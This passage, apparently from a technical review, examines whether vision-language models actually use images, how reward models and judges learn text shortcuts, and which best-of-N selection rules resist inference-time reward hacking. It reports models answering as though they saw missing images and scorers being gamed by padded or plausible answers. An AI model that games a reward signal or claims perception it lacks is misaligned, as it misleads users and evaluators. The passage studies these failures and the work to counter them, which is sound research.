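| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

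(MedXpertQA-MM contains medical questions and MicroVQA contains questions about microscope images.)

The corrected shares are well below 70% to 80%, but they are still large, especially for MMMU-Pro, whose designers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. The figures also conflict with the paper's statement that every model gained less from the images than it scored without them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and gained 39.9 points from them. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points.

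The wording of the prompt affects the result of a blind test. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt didn't mention that it was missing. A blind baseline that asks for guesses can therefore understate how much of a benchmark a model could answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 works differently when it behaves as though an image were present.

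In the most widely quoted result, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat all the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source, so the comparison doesn't show who reads X-rays better. It does show that patterns in ReXVQA's text are enough to produce a record score, as the trained video model had also shown for VSI-Bench.

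### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean, which first tests every model in a comparison without images. It then removes each question that at least one model answered correctly and compares the models, this time with images, on the remaining questions. With three models, this removed 75% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 77% in MicroVQA.

Lucky guesses account for much of this. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.75^3 \approx 58\%$ of four-option questions and $1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$ of five-option questions. B-Clean would therefore discard about half of a perfect benchmark. It would discard fewer good questions if it asked each one several times with the options in a different order and removed only those that a model keeps getting right.

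The method also makes the remaining questions unusually hard. A model that ignored the images and always gave the same answers would score 0 on the cleaned test, not 20% or 25%, because the cleaning removes every question it could get right. The cleaning also tends to remove questions for which general knowledge and the image point to the same answer, and to keep those for which general knowledge is misleading. This may be why GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the rate for guessing. Asadi and colleagues warn that scores after cleaning are meaningful only for comparing the models involved.

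The ranking of the models after cleaning is also uncertain. Their order changed on two of the three benchmarks, which the paper takes as a sign that success without images had distorted the original rankings. Both times, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. After cleaning, they were 1.1 points apart on 428 questions and 2.0 points apart on 514, but each of those scores has a margin of error of more than four points.

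### Whether models use the image when they have it

The study does not support some readers' conclusion that current models cannot see. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, argued in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models* that jobs requiring visual understanding are probably safe until someone develops entirely new techniques. Asadi and colleagues state that they do not claim models never use images. GPT-5.1 scored 44% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and 66% with them, so the images helped with at least some questions. On the others, the model may not have used the image, or may have used it and reached the answer it would have given anyway, and a test without images cannot distinguish the two.

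A more direct test keeps the question and changes the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about X-rays, such as whether a certain abnormality was present. When a model answered correctly, they replaced the X-ray with another patient's. In one version the right answer stayed the same, and in the other it was reversed. A model that read X-rays perfectly would always keep its answer in the first version and reverse it in the second.

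| Model | Accuracy | Changed when the right answer stayed the same | Changed when the right answer was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma clearly used the X-rays. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything, and Mistral changed its answers about equally often whether or not it should have. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3%, better than both LLaVA-Med and Mistral. Accuracy could be even more misleading on a part of the test where every abnormality was present. The text-only model scored 91.8% there, higher than any of the three models that used the X-rays, and a system that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

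A system can use an image and still read it poorly. Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma kept about half of their originally correct answers after a new X-ray made those answers wrong. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

How much a model uses the image also depends on what other text is in the prompt. *ModaLens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues, 2026) swapped X-rays in the same way, usually for another X-ray of the same patient. MedGemma-27B changed its answer in 20.9% of trials when the prompt contained only the question, but in 4.3% when it also contained the radiologist's written report. Following the report is often sensible, but a model can therefore use images in one setting and largely disregard them in another.

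An unchanged answer after the image is swapped is weak evidence that a model ignores the image, because the new image may call for the same answer. In Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues' trials, the finding differed between the two X-rays only about a fifth of the time. For a similar reason, *Verification Mirage* (2026) does not conclude from an unchanged verdict alone that a model checking medical answers ignores the image. Stronger evidence comes from *ModaLens*, where the model, when given the report, changed its answer about as often when the finding was the same (4.8%) as when it differed (4.3%), although these figures come from a slightly different prompt.

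Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for evidence in the models' internal activity. They labelled an answer given with the image as suspect if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and as sound if the model said it could not answer without the image. Simple classifiers could distinguish the two kinds from the model's internal activity while the image was present. The researchers propose that a model may either answer from patterns in the text or form an internal representation of an image that does not exist. The labels limit what the experiment can show, since a model may guess the right answer without the image and still use the image when it is present.

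Newer models also gain from images. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on questions about laboratory results, some with answer options and some without. The benchmark's designers had removed or revised questions that could be answered from the text alone. Removing the images lowered every model's accuracy, on average by 14.5 points from about 35%. The models mentioned the missing image in only 9.2% of cases, but the prompt asked for an answer and did not invite them to decline.

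Ordinary training does little to discourage answering without the image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model that ignores images with the best possible model that uses them. The difference in their training loss is

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q).$$

Here $H(A \mid Q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer $A$ given the question $Q$, $H(A \mid Q, V)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the image $V$ is also known, and $I$ is the information that the image adds. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely given the question, the image adds 1 bit. If the question's wording makes "yes" 90% likely, the image adds only 0.47 bits. A model therefore gains less in training from using the image when the dataset's answers are more predictable from the questions.

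Across datasets covering ten kinds of image, from X-rays to scanned documents, Ahmed and colleagues found that seeing the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 points. They also trained models to decline to answer when the image was blank or did not match the question. Before this training, the models answered 45% to 88% of such questions as though they had seen the right image, and afterwards 3% to 18%. But the models also began to decline some of the questions that came with the right image. For one model, the share was between 3.5% and 25%, depending on the training run.

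## Choosing an answer with a learned verifier or reward model

An open-ended VQA system can sample several answers from a VLM and return one of them. The simplest method is to return the most common answer, but many systems have a second model, or the same model again, judge the candidates. Models can often answer multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, and a judge can take a similar shortcut by preferring the answer that reads best over the one that fits the image.

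### Votes, verifiers and reward models

If a VLM gives the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ to a question, majority vote returns the most frequent one,

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_c \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = c].$$

Researchers call majority voting self-consistency when the model writes out its reasoning before each answer. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* gives an example of how it fails. A prompt mentioned that a seed grows into a tree, but the correct answer, based on the picture, was "leaf". The VLM answered "seed" five times and "leaf" three times, so the vote returned "seed".

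A right answer with a 40% probability can win the vote if the wrong answers are scattered. But a larger pool does not help when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, as with consensus among captions. A perfect judge would need only one right answer in the pool. If each sample has a 20% chance of being right, a pool of eight contains a right answer $1 - 0.8^8 \approx 83\%$ of the time.

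The judge can be a general VLM instructed to pick the best candidate. This is called self-verification if the same VLM wrote the candidates. The judge can also be a reward model, which gives each candidate a numerical score. Developers usually build a reward model from a VLM by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score.

### How the pairwise loss can fall without the image

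Reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same question about the same image, where a person or another model preferred one answer, $a^+$, to the other, $a^-$. Let $r(v, q, a)$ be the score of answer $a$ to question $q$ about image $v$. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(v, q, a^+) - r(v, q, a^-)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

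averaged over all pairs. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2.

Any part of the score that depends only on the image and the question is the same for both answers and cancels out. The image can therefore lower the loss only if the model relates it to the answer's content. A pattern in the text is often easier to learn. Suppose exactly one answer in every pair contains an irrelevant detail, and it is the rejected answer in 90% of pairs. A model that ignores the image and deducts $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ points for such details ranks 90% of pairs correctly, with an average loss of 0.33.

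The text rule also weakens the training signal for learning anything else. The signal from a pair has strength $1 - \sigma(\cdot)$, which is now only 0.1 for the pairs that the rule gets right. The image can still help with the other 10%, but some of those few pairs may be mislabeled.

### Reward models that learn from the text

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, looked for such shortcuts in the preference datasets VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. They trained a reward model from the VLM InternVL2-8B on each dataset and tested every model on all three. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on held-out pairs from the dataset used in training and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. The model trained on POVID got every POVID pair right but scored 47.8%, slightly below chance, on one of the other datasets.

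Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy on the training distribution by only 1.2 points on average, so the text contained almost everything the models needed to score well there. When the models had images in training but not in testing, accuracy fell by 2.8 points, so they had learned to use the images for at least a few pairs.

POVID creates its rejected answers by inserting false statements into good ones, and the insertions often describe things that the question did not ask about. A model can therefore learn to reject irrelevant description without checking whether it is true. Length is another clue, but a preference for short answers learned from POVID would usually be wrong on RLHF-V, because the preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs. Length was not the main clue, though, because text-only models did almost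 as well on test sets balanced for length.

To measure how much a reward model depends on such clues, Li and colleagues trained a second model on the same data with the images removed. They used it to divide the pairs from another dataset into those it ordered correctly and those it got wrong, and compared the original model's accuracy on the two groups. The difference, which they call shortcut-failure degradation, averaged 39.5 points and ranged from 14.2 to 57.5. Some of this difference would appear even without shortcuts, because two models built from the same VLM will tend to get the same pairs wrong.

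Their remedy trains the two models side by side and multiplies the main model's loss on each pair by

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the text-only model's loss on that pair. Suppose the main model's loss is 0.5. If the text-only model finds the pair easy, with a loss of 0.05, the weight is 0.09. If it gets the pair badly wrong, with a loss of 2, the weight is 0.8. A mislabelled pair that both models get equally wrong receives a weight of 0.5, so the method does not concentrate on labelling errors. The text-only model has no further use after training, and selection costs no more than before.

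Reweighting raised average accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% but lowered it on the training distribution from 91.4% to 90.2%, so a developer who tested only on held-out pairs from the training dataset would have kept the original method.

Li and colleagues also used the reward models to select answers. InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question, and GPT-4o graded the one that the reward model scored highest. The three benchmarks, each with its own scale, cover general visual skills (MM-Vet), open-ended helpfulness (LLaVA-Bench) and freedom from hallucination (MMHal-V).

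| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Selecting with the standard POVID model on LLaVA-Bench and the standard RLHF-V model on MM-Vet clearly gave worse output than no selection. With reweighting, selection helped in all nine cases, though only slightly for POVID on LLaVA-Bench. The training data mattered at least as much as reweighting, since the standard VLFeedback model beat the reweighted models trained on the other two datasets on both MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench. VLFeedback's preferences come from AI models, which may have given it an advantage with an AI grader.

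### Models that judge their own answers

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aha Moment Revisited*, compared majority vote with self-verification on 754 geometry problems from GeoQA. Each of six VLMs wrote four answers to each problem. For self-verification, the model then saw the problem and its four answers, with or without the image, and chose one. All the models except Qwen2-VL-2B had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length.

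| Model | Single answer | Own choice, with image | Own choice, no image | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13.8% | 16.3% | 15.6% | 16.0% |
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9% | 28.9% | 28.2% | 30.2% |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 44.2% |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2% | 27.5% | 31.6% | 46.4% |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3% | 44.3% | 46.2% | 52.1% |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1% | 59.9% | 59.8% | 61.9% |

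Majority vote beat self-verification with the image for four of the six models and lost by less than half a point for the other two. When Wu and colleagues tried eight answers on the five reasoning models, majority vote beat self-verification for all five.

Their most striking claim, that the models verify better without the image, holds for only two of the six models on GeoQA with four answers, both of them VLAA-Thinker models. For the other four, the image raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.7 points. With eight answers, withholding the image also helped R1-VL-7B, but only by 0.4 points, and VLAA-Thinker-7B's gain from withholding it shrank from 1.9 points to 0.6.

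The VLAA-Thinker results are also weak evidence about vision. Wu and colleagues note that these models tended to solve the problem again instead of judging the answers as instructed. A random choice among a model's four answers should be right about as often as a single answer, or about 44% of the time for VLAA-Thinker-3B. Its score of 27.5% therefore probably reflects a failure to choose properly more than poor judgement. Withholding the image may have helped only because it made solving the problem again harder.

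Wu and colleagues repeated the test with the five reasoning models on MathVista, a set of 1,000 mathematical questions about diagrams and photographs. Majority vote won all ten comparisons, five with four answers and five with eight. The image helped self-verification in five of the ten and hurt it in the other five. With four answers, the image lowered R1-VL-7B's accuracy from 63.8% to 59.3% but raised VLAA-Thinker-7B's from 58.2% to 65.5%. Averaged over all ten comparisons, the image raised self-verification accuracy only slightly, from 57.8% to 58.5%.

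The instruction may be partly responsible, because the model was asked which of the texts better answered the question and was not told to check them against the picture.

### Studies in which a judge helped

*When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges improved answers on three VQA benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters wrote the answers, and separate InternVL3 models with 2 to 38 billion parameters judged them. Larger judges generally helped more. Self-verification also did better than majority vote in this study. Over five benchmarks, the smaller Qwen model averaged 55.1% with a single answer, 55.9% with majority vote and 57.5% with self-verification.

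These judges had a different job from those in Wu and colleagues' study. They saw one answer at a time and replied yes or no, and a "no" made the model try again. This procedure tolerates a weak judge. Suppose 55% of first answers are right, and the judge rejects 40% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. If a retry corrects 30% of the rejected wrong answers and spoils 20% of the rejected right ones, accuracy changes by

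$$0.45 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \;-\; 0.55 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 \approx +3.2 \text{ points},$$

although the judge missed most of the errors. A retry can also produce an answer that was not in any earlier pool, which best-of-N cannot do.

The wording of the instruction made a large difference. With five versions of a yes-or-no instruction, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on the VQA dataset ranged from 47.2% to 52.4%, and no version was best on every benchmark. When the model first wrote and answered its own checking questions, it did worse the more questions it wrote. On TableVQA, which has questions about tables, accuracy fell from 53.7% with one checking question to 51.4% with three, below the 52.8% for a single unchecked answer.

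Zhu and colleagues then trained the models to predict whether their own answers were right and averaged the predictions from all five instructions. The smaller Qwen model's average across the five benchmarks rose to 63.1%. It is unclear how much of this gain came from learning to verify, because the scores they report for training without the verification objective are identical to the untrained model's on every benchmark for all three VLMs. Identical scores are very unlikely if they trained and tested such a model.

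*Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues, 2025) also used judges to choose among sampled answers, as Wu and colleagues did, but the answering model was not the only judge. Gemini 2 was the verifier for every model in the table below on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions. On MathVista, the open models (the first three rows) had no help from closed models.

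| Model that wrote the answers | MathVista, vote | MathVista, best-of-N | MMMU, vote | MMMU, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.6% | 75.4% | 45.2% | 47.1% |
| Mulberry-8B | 70.6% | 64.5% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 73.5% | 66.4% | 42.9% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.4% | 85.8% | 62.5% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.3% | 72.5% | – | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | – | 38.6% | 43.8% |

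Majority vote scored highest for all three open models on MathVista, in line with Wu and colleagues' results. On MMMU, where the verifier was stronger, best-of-N scored highest for four of the five models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 5.1 points higher with Gemini 2 as the verifier than with majority vote, so a strong model can apparently also judge answers from its own family. For the three open models, selecting answers by the model's own confidence scored 1.4 to 4.7 points below selecting with Gemini 2.

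The MathVista percentages are all consistent with a test of 211 questions, so each has a margin of error of about six points and the smaller differences may be chance. Selection did not always improve scores, since InternVL2.5-8B did better on MMMU with a single reasoned answer (45.2%) than with the vote or the verifier.

The judge's strength and its task therefore each explain some of the disagreement between studies. The type of question probably matters too. Independent attempts at a calculation seldom produce the same wrong number, which favours voting. On a factual question, a model may repeat the same wrong answer, and a more accurate judge can correct it only if the candidates also include the right one.

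### Gains that come from the answer format

Many studies compare a method that selects among candidates containing written reasoning with a single short answer, which mixes the effects of selection and reasoning. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) reports results that separate the two. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-2B on WeMath (mathematics), LogicVista (logic) and RealWorldQA (mostly perception of everyday scenes).

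| Method | WeMath | LogicVista | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short answer | 35.5% | 32.6% | 65.1% |
| One answer with reasoning | 55.9% | 38.0% | 60.7% |
| Majority vote with reasoning | 64.3% | 46.9% | 64.3% |

On WeMath, reasoning supplied about 20 of the 29 points gained and voting supplied the rest. On RealWorldQA, voting also did better than a single reasoned answer, but it only made up most of the loss from reasoning. Sammani and colleagues found that the models attended to the image mainly at the start of their reasoning and then relied increasingly on their own text. After about 200 words or word pieces, deleting the image from the model's memory hardly affected accuracy.

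Answer format may also explain why one study found little benefit from selection. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025) drew eight answers from SmolVLM2, a 2.2-billion-parameter model. Its average score over nine benchmarks was 43.8 for a single answer, 42.8 when it chose among its own answers and 36.4 with majority vote. Nearly all of the vote's loss came from AI2D, a multiple-choice test about diagrams, where accuracy fell from 68.5% to 3.1%. A score so far below guessing suggests that the system failed to extract the chosen options from the text. Without AI2D, the average is 40.7 for a single answer and 40.6 for the vote. Sammani and colleagues add that SmolVLM2 often ignores instructions to reason, which would leave little for a vote to improve.

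*It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* shows how answer format can make a selection rule look better than it is. The method it examines tests whether an answer stays the same after harmless changes to the image, such as cropping or a change of brightness. Qwen2.5-VL-7B first wrote eight reasoned answers, then gave 24 short answers to altered versions of the image. Candidates gained support when the short answers matched them. On TextVQA, a benchmark about text in photographs, majority vote over the eight reasoned answers scored 54.4%, and the new method scored 86.2%.

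The 31.8-point gain may not mean that the method favoured answers grounded in the image. When the model gave the 24 short answers to the original image instead, a plain vote over all 32 answers scored 87.6%. On the other three benchmarks, the two methods also differed by no more than 1.4 points.

The control changed both the number of answers and their format. The number alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because a vote over four reasoned answers did no worse (57.0%) than the vote over eight. Short answers suit TextVQA, where the scoring requires an exact match. A 256-token limit on reasoned responses may also have cut off some answers. For the VLM LLaVA-OneVision, whose reasoned answers already scored 78.8%, short answers added only 2.5 points.

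The altered images affected the scores. In an earlier run that replaced them with blank images, accuracy on TextVQA fell from 87.7% to 7.9%. A selection signal can therefore depend heavily on the image and still choose no better than a vote over ordinary short answers.

### What sways a VLM judge

Vision-language models (VLMs) used as judges may rely mostly on the text even when given the image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had VLMs compare pairs of answers and measured how often the models' choices matched people's. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's choices matched in 66.5% of cases with the image and 65.5% without it. On another, the figures were 61.1% and 57.9%.

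Model judges strongly preferred the more informative answer (the one with more explanation, context or detail). GPT-4o chose the same answer as people 85.3% of the time when people preferred the more informative one, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one, usually because the other was wrong. Its overall accuracy looked respectable because people preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of the benchmark's pairs. If that share were half, its accuracy would be about 56%, close to chance. A pool of sampled answers could easily contain a larger share of detailed but wrong candidates than the benchmark does.

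Length explains only part of this preference. When Zou and colleagues kept only answers of similar length, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 59.0 points to 44.6. GPT-4o's bias may be exaggerated because GPT-4o itself labeled which answers were more informative, but Gemini 2.5 Flash also had a gap, of 40.6 points.

Zou and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge correct both answers against the image, merge them into one text and compare the original answers with that text. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose to 75.8%. When people had preferred the less informative answer, agreement rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still worse than chance. A simpler method, in which the judge wrote its own answer first and compared the candidates with it, slightly lowered overall agreement because the judge rejected correct details missing from its own answer.

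Judges differ widely in how much their grades depend on the image. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) had 26 models grade responses from 1 to 10, then grade them again with the image replaced by a black or unrelated one. The table gives the average drop in grade as a share of the largest possible drop.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68% | 96% |
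| o3 | 28% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 8% | 21% |

At GPT-5.1's average rate, a response with a grade of 9 would still get about 6.6 when paired with an unrelated image. Harmless changes to the image also moved the grades, by 11% of the largest possible change for Gemini 3 Pro and 26% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Noise of this size can decide between two similar candidates.

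An explanation that wasn't written to persuade can still make a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 judges the same answers with and without explanations. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers shown alone and 29.7% of those shown with a plain justification. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect. Two of the newest judges instead rejected more wrong answers when a plain justification was included. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 28.1% to 38.5%.

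The judges also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. Their ability to tell right from wrong did not clearly change on average. If a judge's impressions of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, as is usually assumed, the average rejection rates without explanations imply that a judge would rank a right answer above a wrong one about 65% of the time.

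When a system accepts or rejects one answer at a time, a more lenient verifier accepts more wrong answers. In best-of-N selection, raising all scores equally does not change which answer is chosen. The danger is greatest when only some answers in the pool come with explanations, because a wrong answer with a plausible explanation can then outscore a right answer without one.

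## Selection rules that depend less on the top score

Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest score, even if its lead is tiny and it looks nothing like a normal caption. Developers can change the scorer, for instance by retraining it on bad captions, training reward models to avoid text shortcuts, or averaging several metrics. They can also keep the scorer and the candidate pool and change the selection rule.

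Suppose a photograph shows a terrier asleep on a striped rug next to a tennis ball, and a captioner writes five captions.

| Caption | Score | Similarity to the others | Log probability | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A dog lying on a rug with a ball | 0.80 | 0.58 | −9 | 0.10 |
| B. A dog on a rug | 0.62 | 0.47 | −5 | 0.05 |
| C. A terrier asleep beside a tennis ball on a striped rug | 0.84 | 0.31 | −18 | 0.30 |
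| D. A dog chasing a ball | 0.60 | 0.42 | −9 | 0.10 |
| E. A dog with a ball on a rug with a ball and ball | 0.90 | 0.53 | −12 | 1.00 |

The similarities use the same word-overlap measure as the earlier four-caption example, and the other numbers are hypothetical. The log probability is the logarithm of the probability the captioner assigns to the caption. Unfamiliarity measures how much the caption differs from the captioner's usual output. A person would probably rank C first, which is accurate and detailed, and A second. Best-of-N returns E, which is repetitive.

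### Adding closeness to the other candidates

Regularised best-of-N adds a second term to the score. In one version, this term is the candidate's average similarity to the rest of the pool, as in consensus selection:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i}\left[s(y_i) + \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} u(y_i, y_j)\right].$$

With $\beta = 0$ the rule is best-of-N, and with a very large $\beta$ it is consensus selection. The rule assumes that most candidates in the pool are sound and that overrated ones differ from them.

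In the example, caption E scores 0.10 higher than A, but its similarity is only 0.05 lower because the words E repeats also occur in other captions. The rule therefore returns A only if $\beta$ is above about 2. It never returns C, which has a lower score and a lower similarity than E.

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, tested this rule on text. Two language models wrote up to 128 responses to each instruction, and three reward models scored them. A stronger reward model called Eurus graded the chosen responses, with no human judges. The rule beat both best-of-N and consensus selection in most settings, but had little or no advantage when the scorer and Eurus agreed closely.

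### Adding the model's own probability

The second term can instead be the probability that the model assigns to the candidate:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i}\left[s(y_i) + \beta \log p(y_i)\right].$$

This follows from penalising the KL divergence between the selection rule and the model, because a rule that always returns $y_i$ has a divergence of $-\log p(y_i)$. The rule relies on probable outputs being good ones.

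In the example, the rule returns A when $\beta$ is between 0.033 and 0.045. Above 0.045, it returns B, "A dog on a rug", because short captions have fewer words that could lower their probability.

Jinnai and colleagues found that this version barely improved on best-of-N. They note that a rule based only on probability treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as entirely different outputs, although they mean the same thing. For 128 responses to one instruction, $-\log p$ ranged from 627 to 5,870, so this term can easily outweigh the score.

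Ichihara and colleagues compared both versions with best-of-N, using 128 responses per instruction, five scorers and Eurus as the grader. They also tried a simpler rule that subtracts $\beta$ divided by the response's length, which favours longer responses. The table gives the results on instructions that test harmlessness. Each of the last four columns shows how often the rule's choice beat best-of-N's choice, counting ties as half a win.

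| Scorer | Correlation with grader | Random choice | Closeness | Model probability | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7% | 62.2% | 46.9% | 54.8% |
| SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3% | 57.1% | 40.4% | 54.2% |
| PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| OASST | 0.37 | 26.7% | 52.1% | 48.2% | 52.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1% | 49.9% | 47.4% | 51.6% |

The closeness rule helped substantially only with the two poorest scorers. With SHP-Large, a random response beat the best-of-N choice more often than not, so a developer would have done better to discard the scorer. On the other two sets of instructions, the closeness rule won between 49.0% and 52.5% of comparisons, whichever scorer was used.

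The model-probability rule did not win more than half of its comparisons on any of the three sets, and with one scorer it won only 13.9%. The best setting was always the smallest $\beta$ tried, 0.0001, which suggests that even this value gave the probabilities too much weight.

The length rule's success is hard to interpret because the grader is also a reward model and may give higher scores to long responses. For captions, a length bonus could reward the padding that a better rule should prevent.

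Ichihara and colleagues also proved that randomised versions of the closeness and probability rules maximise quality in the worst case if the scorer's errors stay within certain limits. In practice, the randomised probability rule won at most 42.3% of comparisons with best-of-N and often did worse than random choice. They suggest that the scorer's errors may have exceeded the limits.

### Drawing at random in proportion to the score

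Soft best-of-N draws one candidate from the pool, with probabilities

$$P(y_i) = \frac{e^{\beta s(y_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{\beta s(y_j)}}.$$

This reduces the influence of a narrow lead. It assumes that candidates just below the top are good enough to be worth returning instead.

At $\beta = 10$, the example system would return the repetitive caption E 49% of the time, C 27% and A 18%. At $\beta = 50$ it would return E 95% of the time. No setting excludes E, because the highest-scoring candidate always has a probability of at least $1/N$, here 20%. A smaller pool has a similar effect and takes less computation. If the captioner had produced only two of these five captions, chosen at random, best-of-N would return E 40% of the time.

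In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) use the term "hedging" for deliberately weakening selection. They prove that, for a broad family of selection rules, average true quality either steadily rises, steadily falls, or has a single turning point as selection gets stronger. A search for the best selection strength therefore cannot get stuck at an inferior local maximum.

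Soft best-of-N works best at the $\beta$ where score and true quality are uncorrelated among the responses it returns. If higher-scoring responses are still better on average, the rule should favor high scores more strongly, and if they are worse, less strongly.

Their method, HedgeTune, finds this point from a sample of responses that have both scores and true ratings. It can also tune the pool size, whether that size is fixed or drawn from a Poisson distribution. The random version, Best-of-Poisson, comes very close to the best possible trade-off between a high score and a small KL divergence from the model.

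In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 responses to one prompt and a scorer that was accurate except in the top 5% of its scores, where higher scores meant lower quality. With pools of about 50 or more responses, soft best-of-N at its best setting achieved about 10% higher average quality than best-of-N.

They then trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, which served as the measure of true quality. In cases where best-of-N eventually got worse, soft selection with a tuned $\beta$ reached peak quality without the decline. Tuning the pool size also prevented the decline, so much of the benefit does not require random selection.

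### Limiting how much selection can favour one output

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, also choose at random, but their rule gives low-scoring candidates no chance at all. It multiplies the model's probability of producing each response by the weight

$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s(y) - t}{\beta}\right),$$

where $t$ is a threshold set so that the average weight is 1. This maximises the expected score minus $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far selection moves the output from the model's own distribution and penalises large increases in any response's probability especially heavily.

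With $\beta = 0.1$, the threshold for the five captions is 0.68. The rule then returns E 44% of the time, C 32% and A 24%, and never returns B or D. If $\beta$ is 0.012 or less, it always returns E.

The advantage appears when the pool is large. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed $1 + 1/\beta$, which is 11 when $\beta = 0.1$. A flaw present in 1% of the model's captions could then appear in at most 11% of those selected, however many candidates the system drew. With best-of-256, the same flaw could appear in 92% of selected captions.

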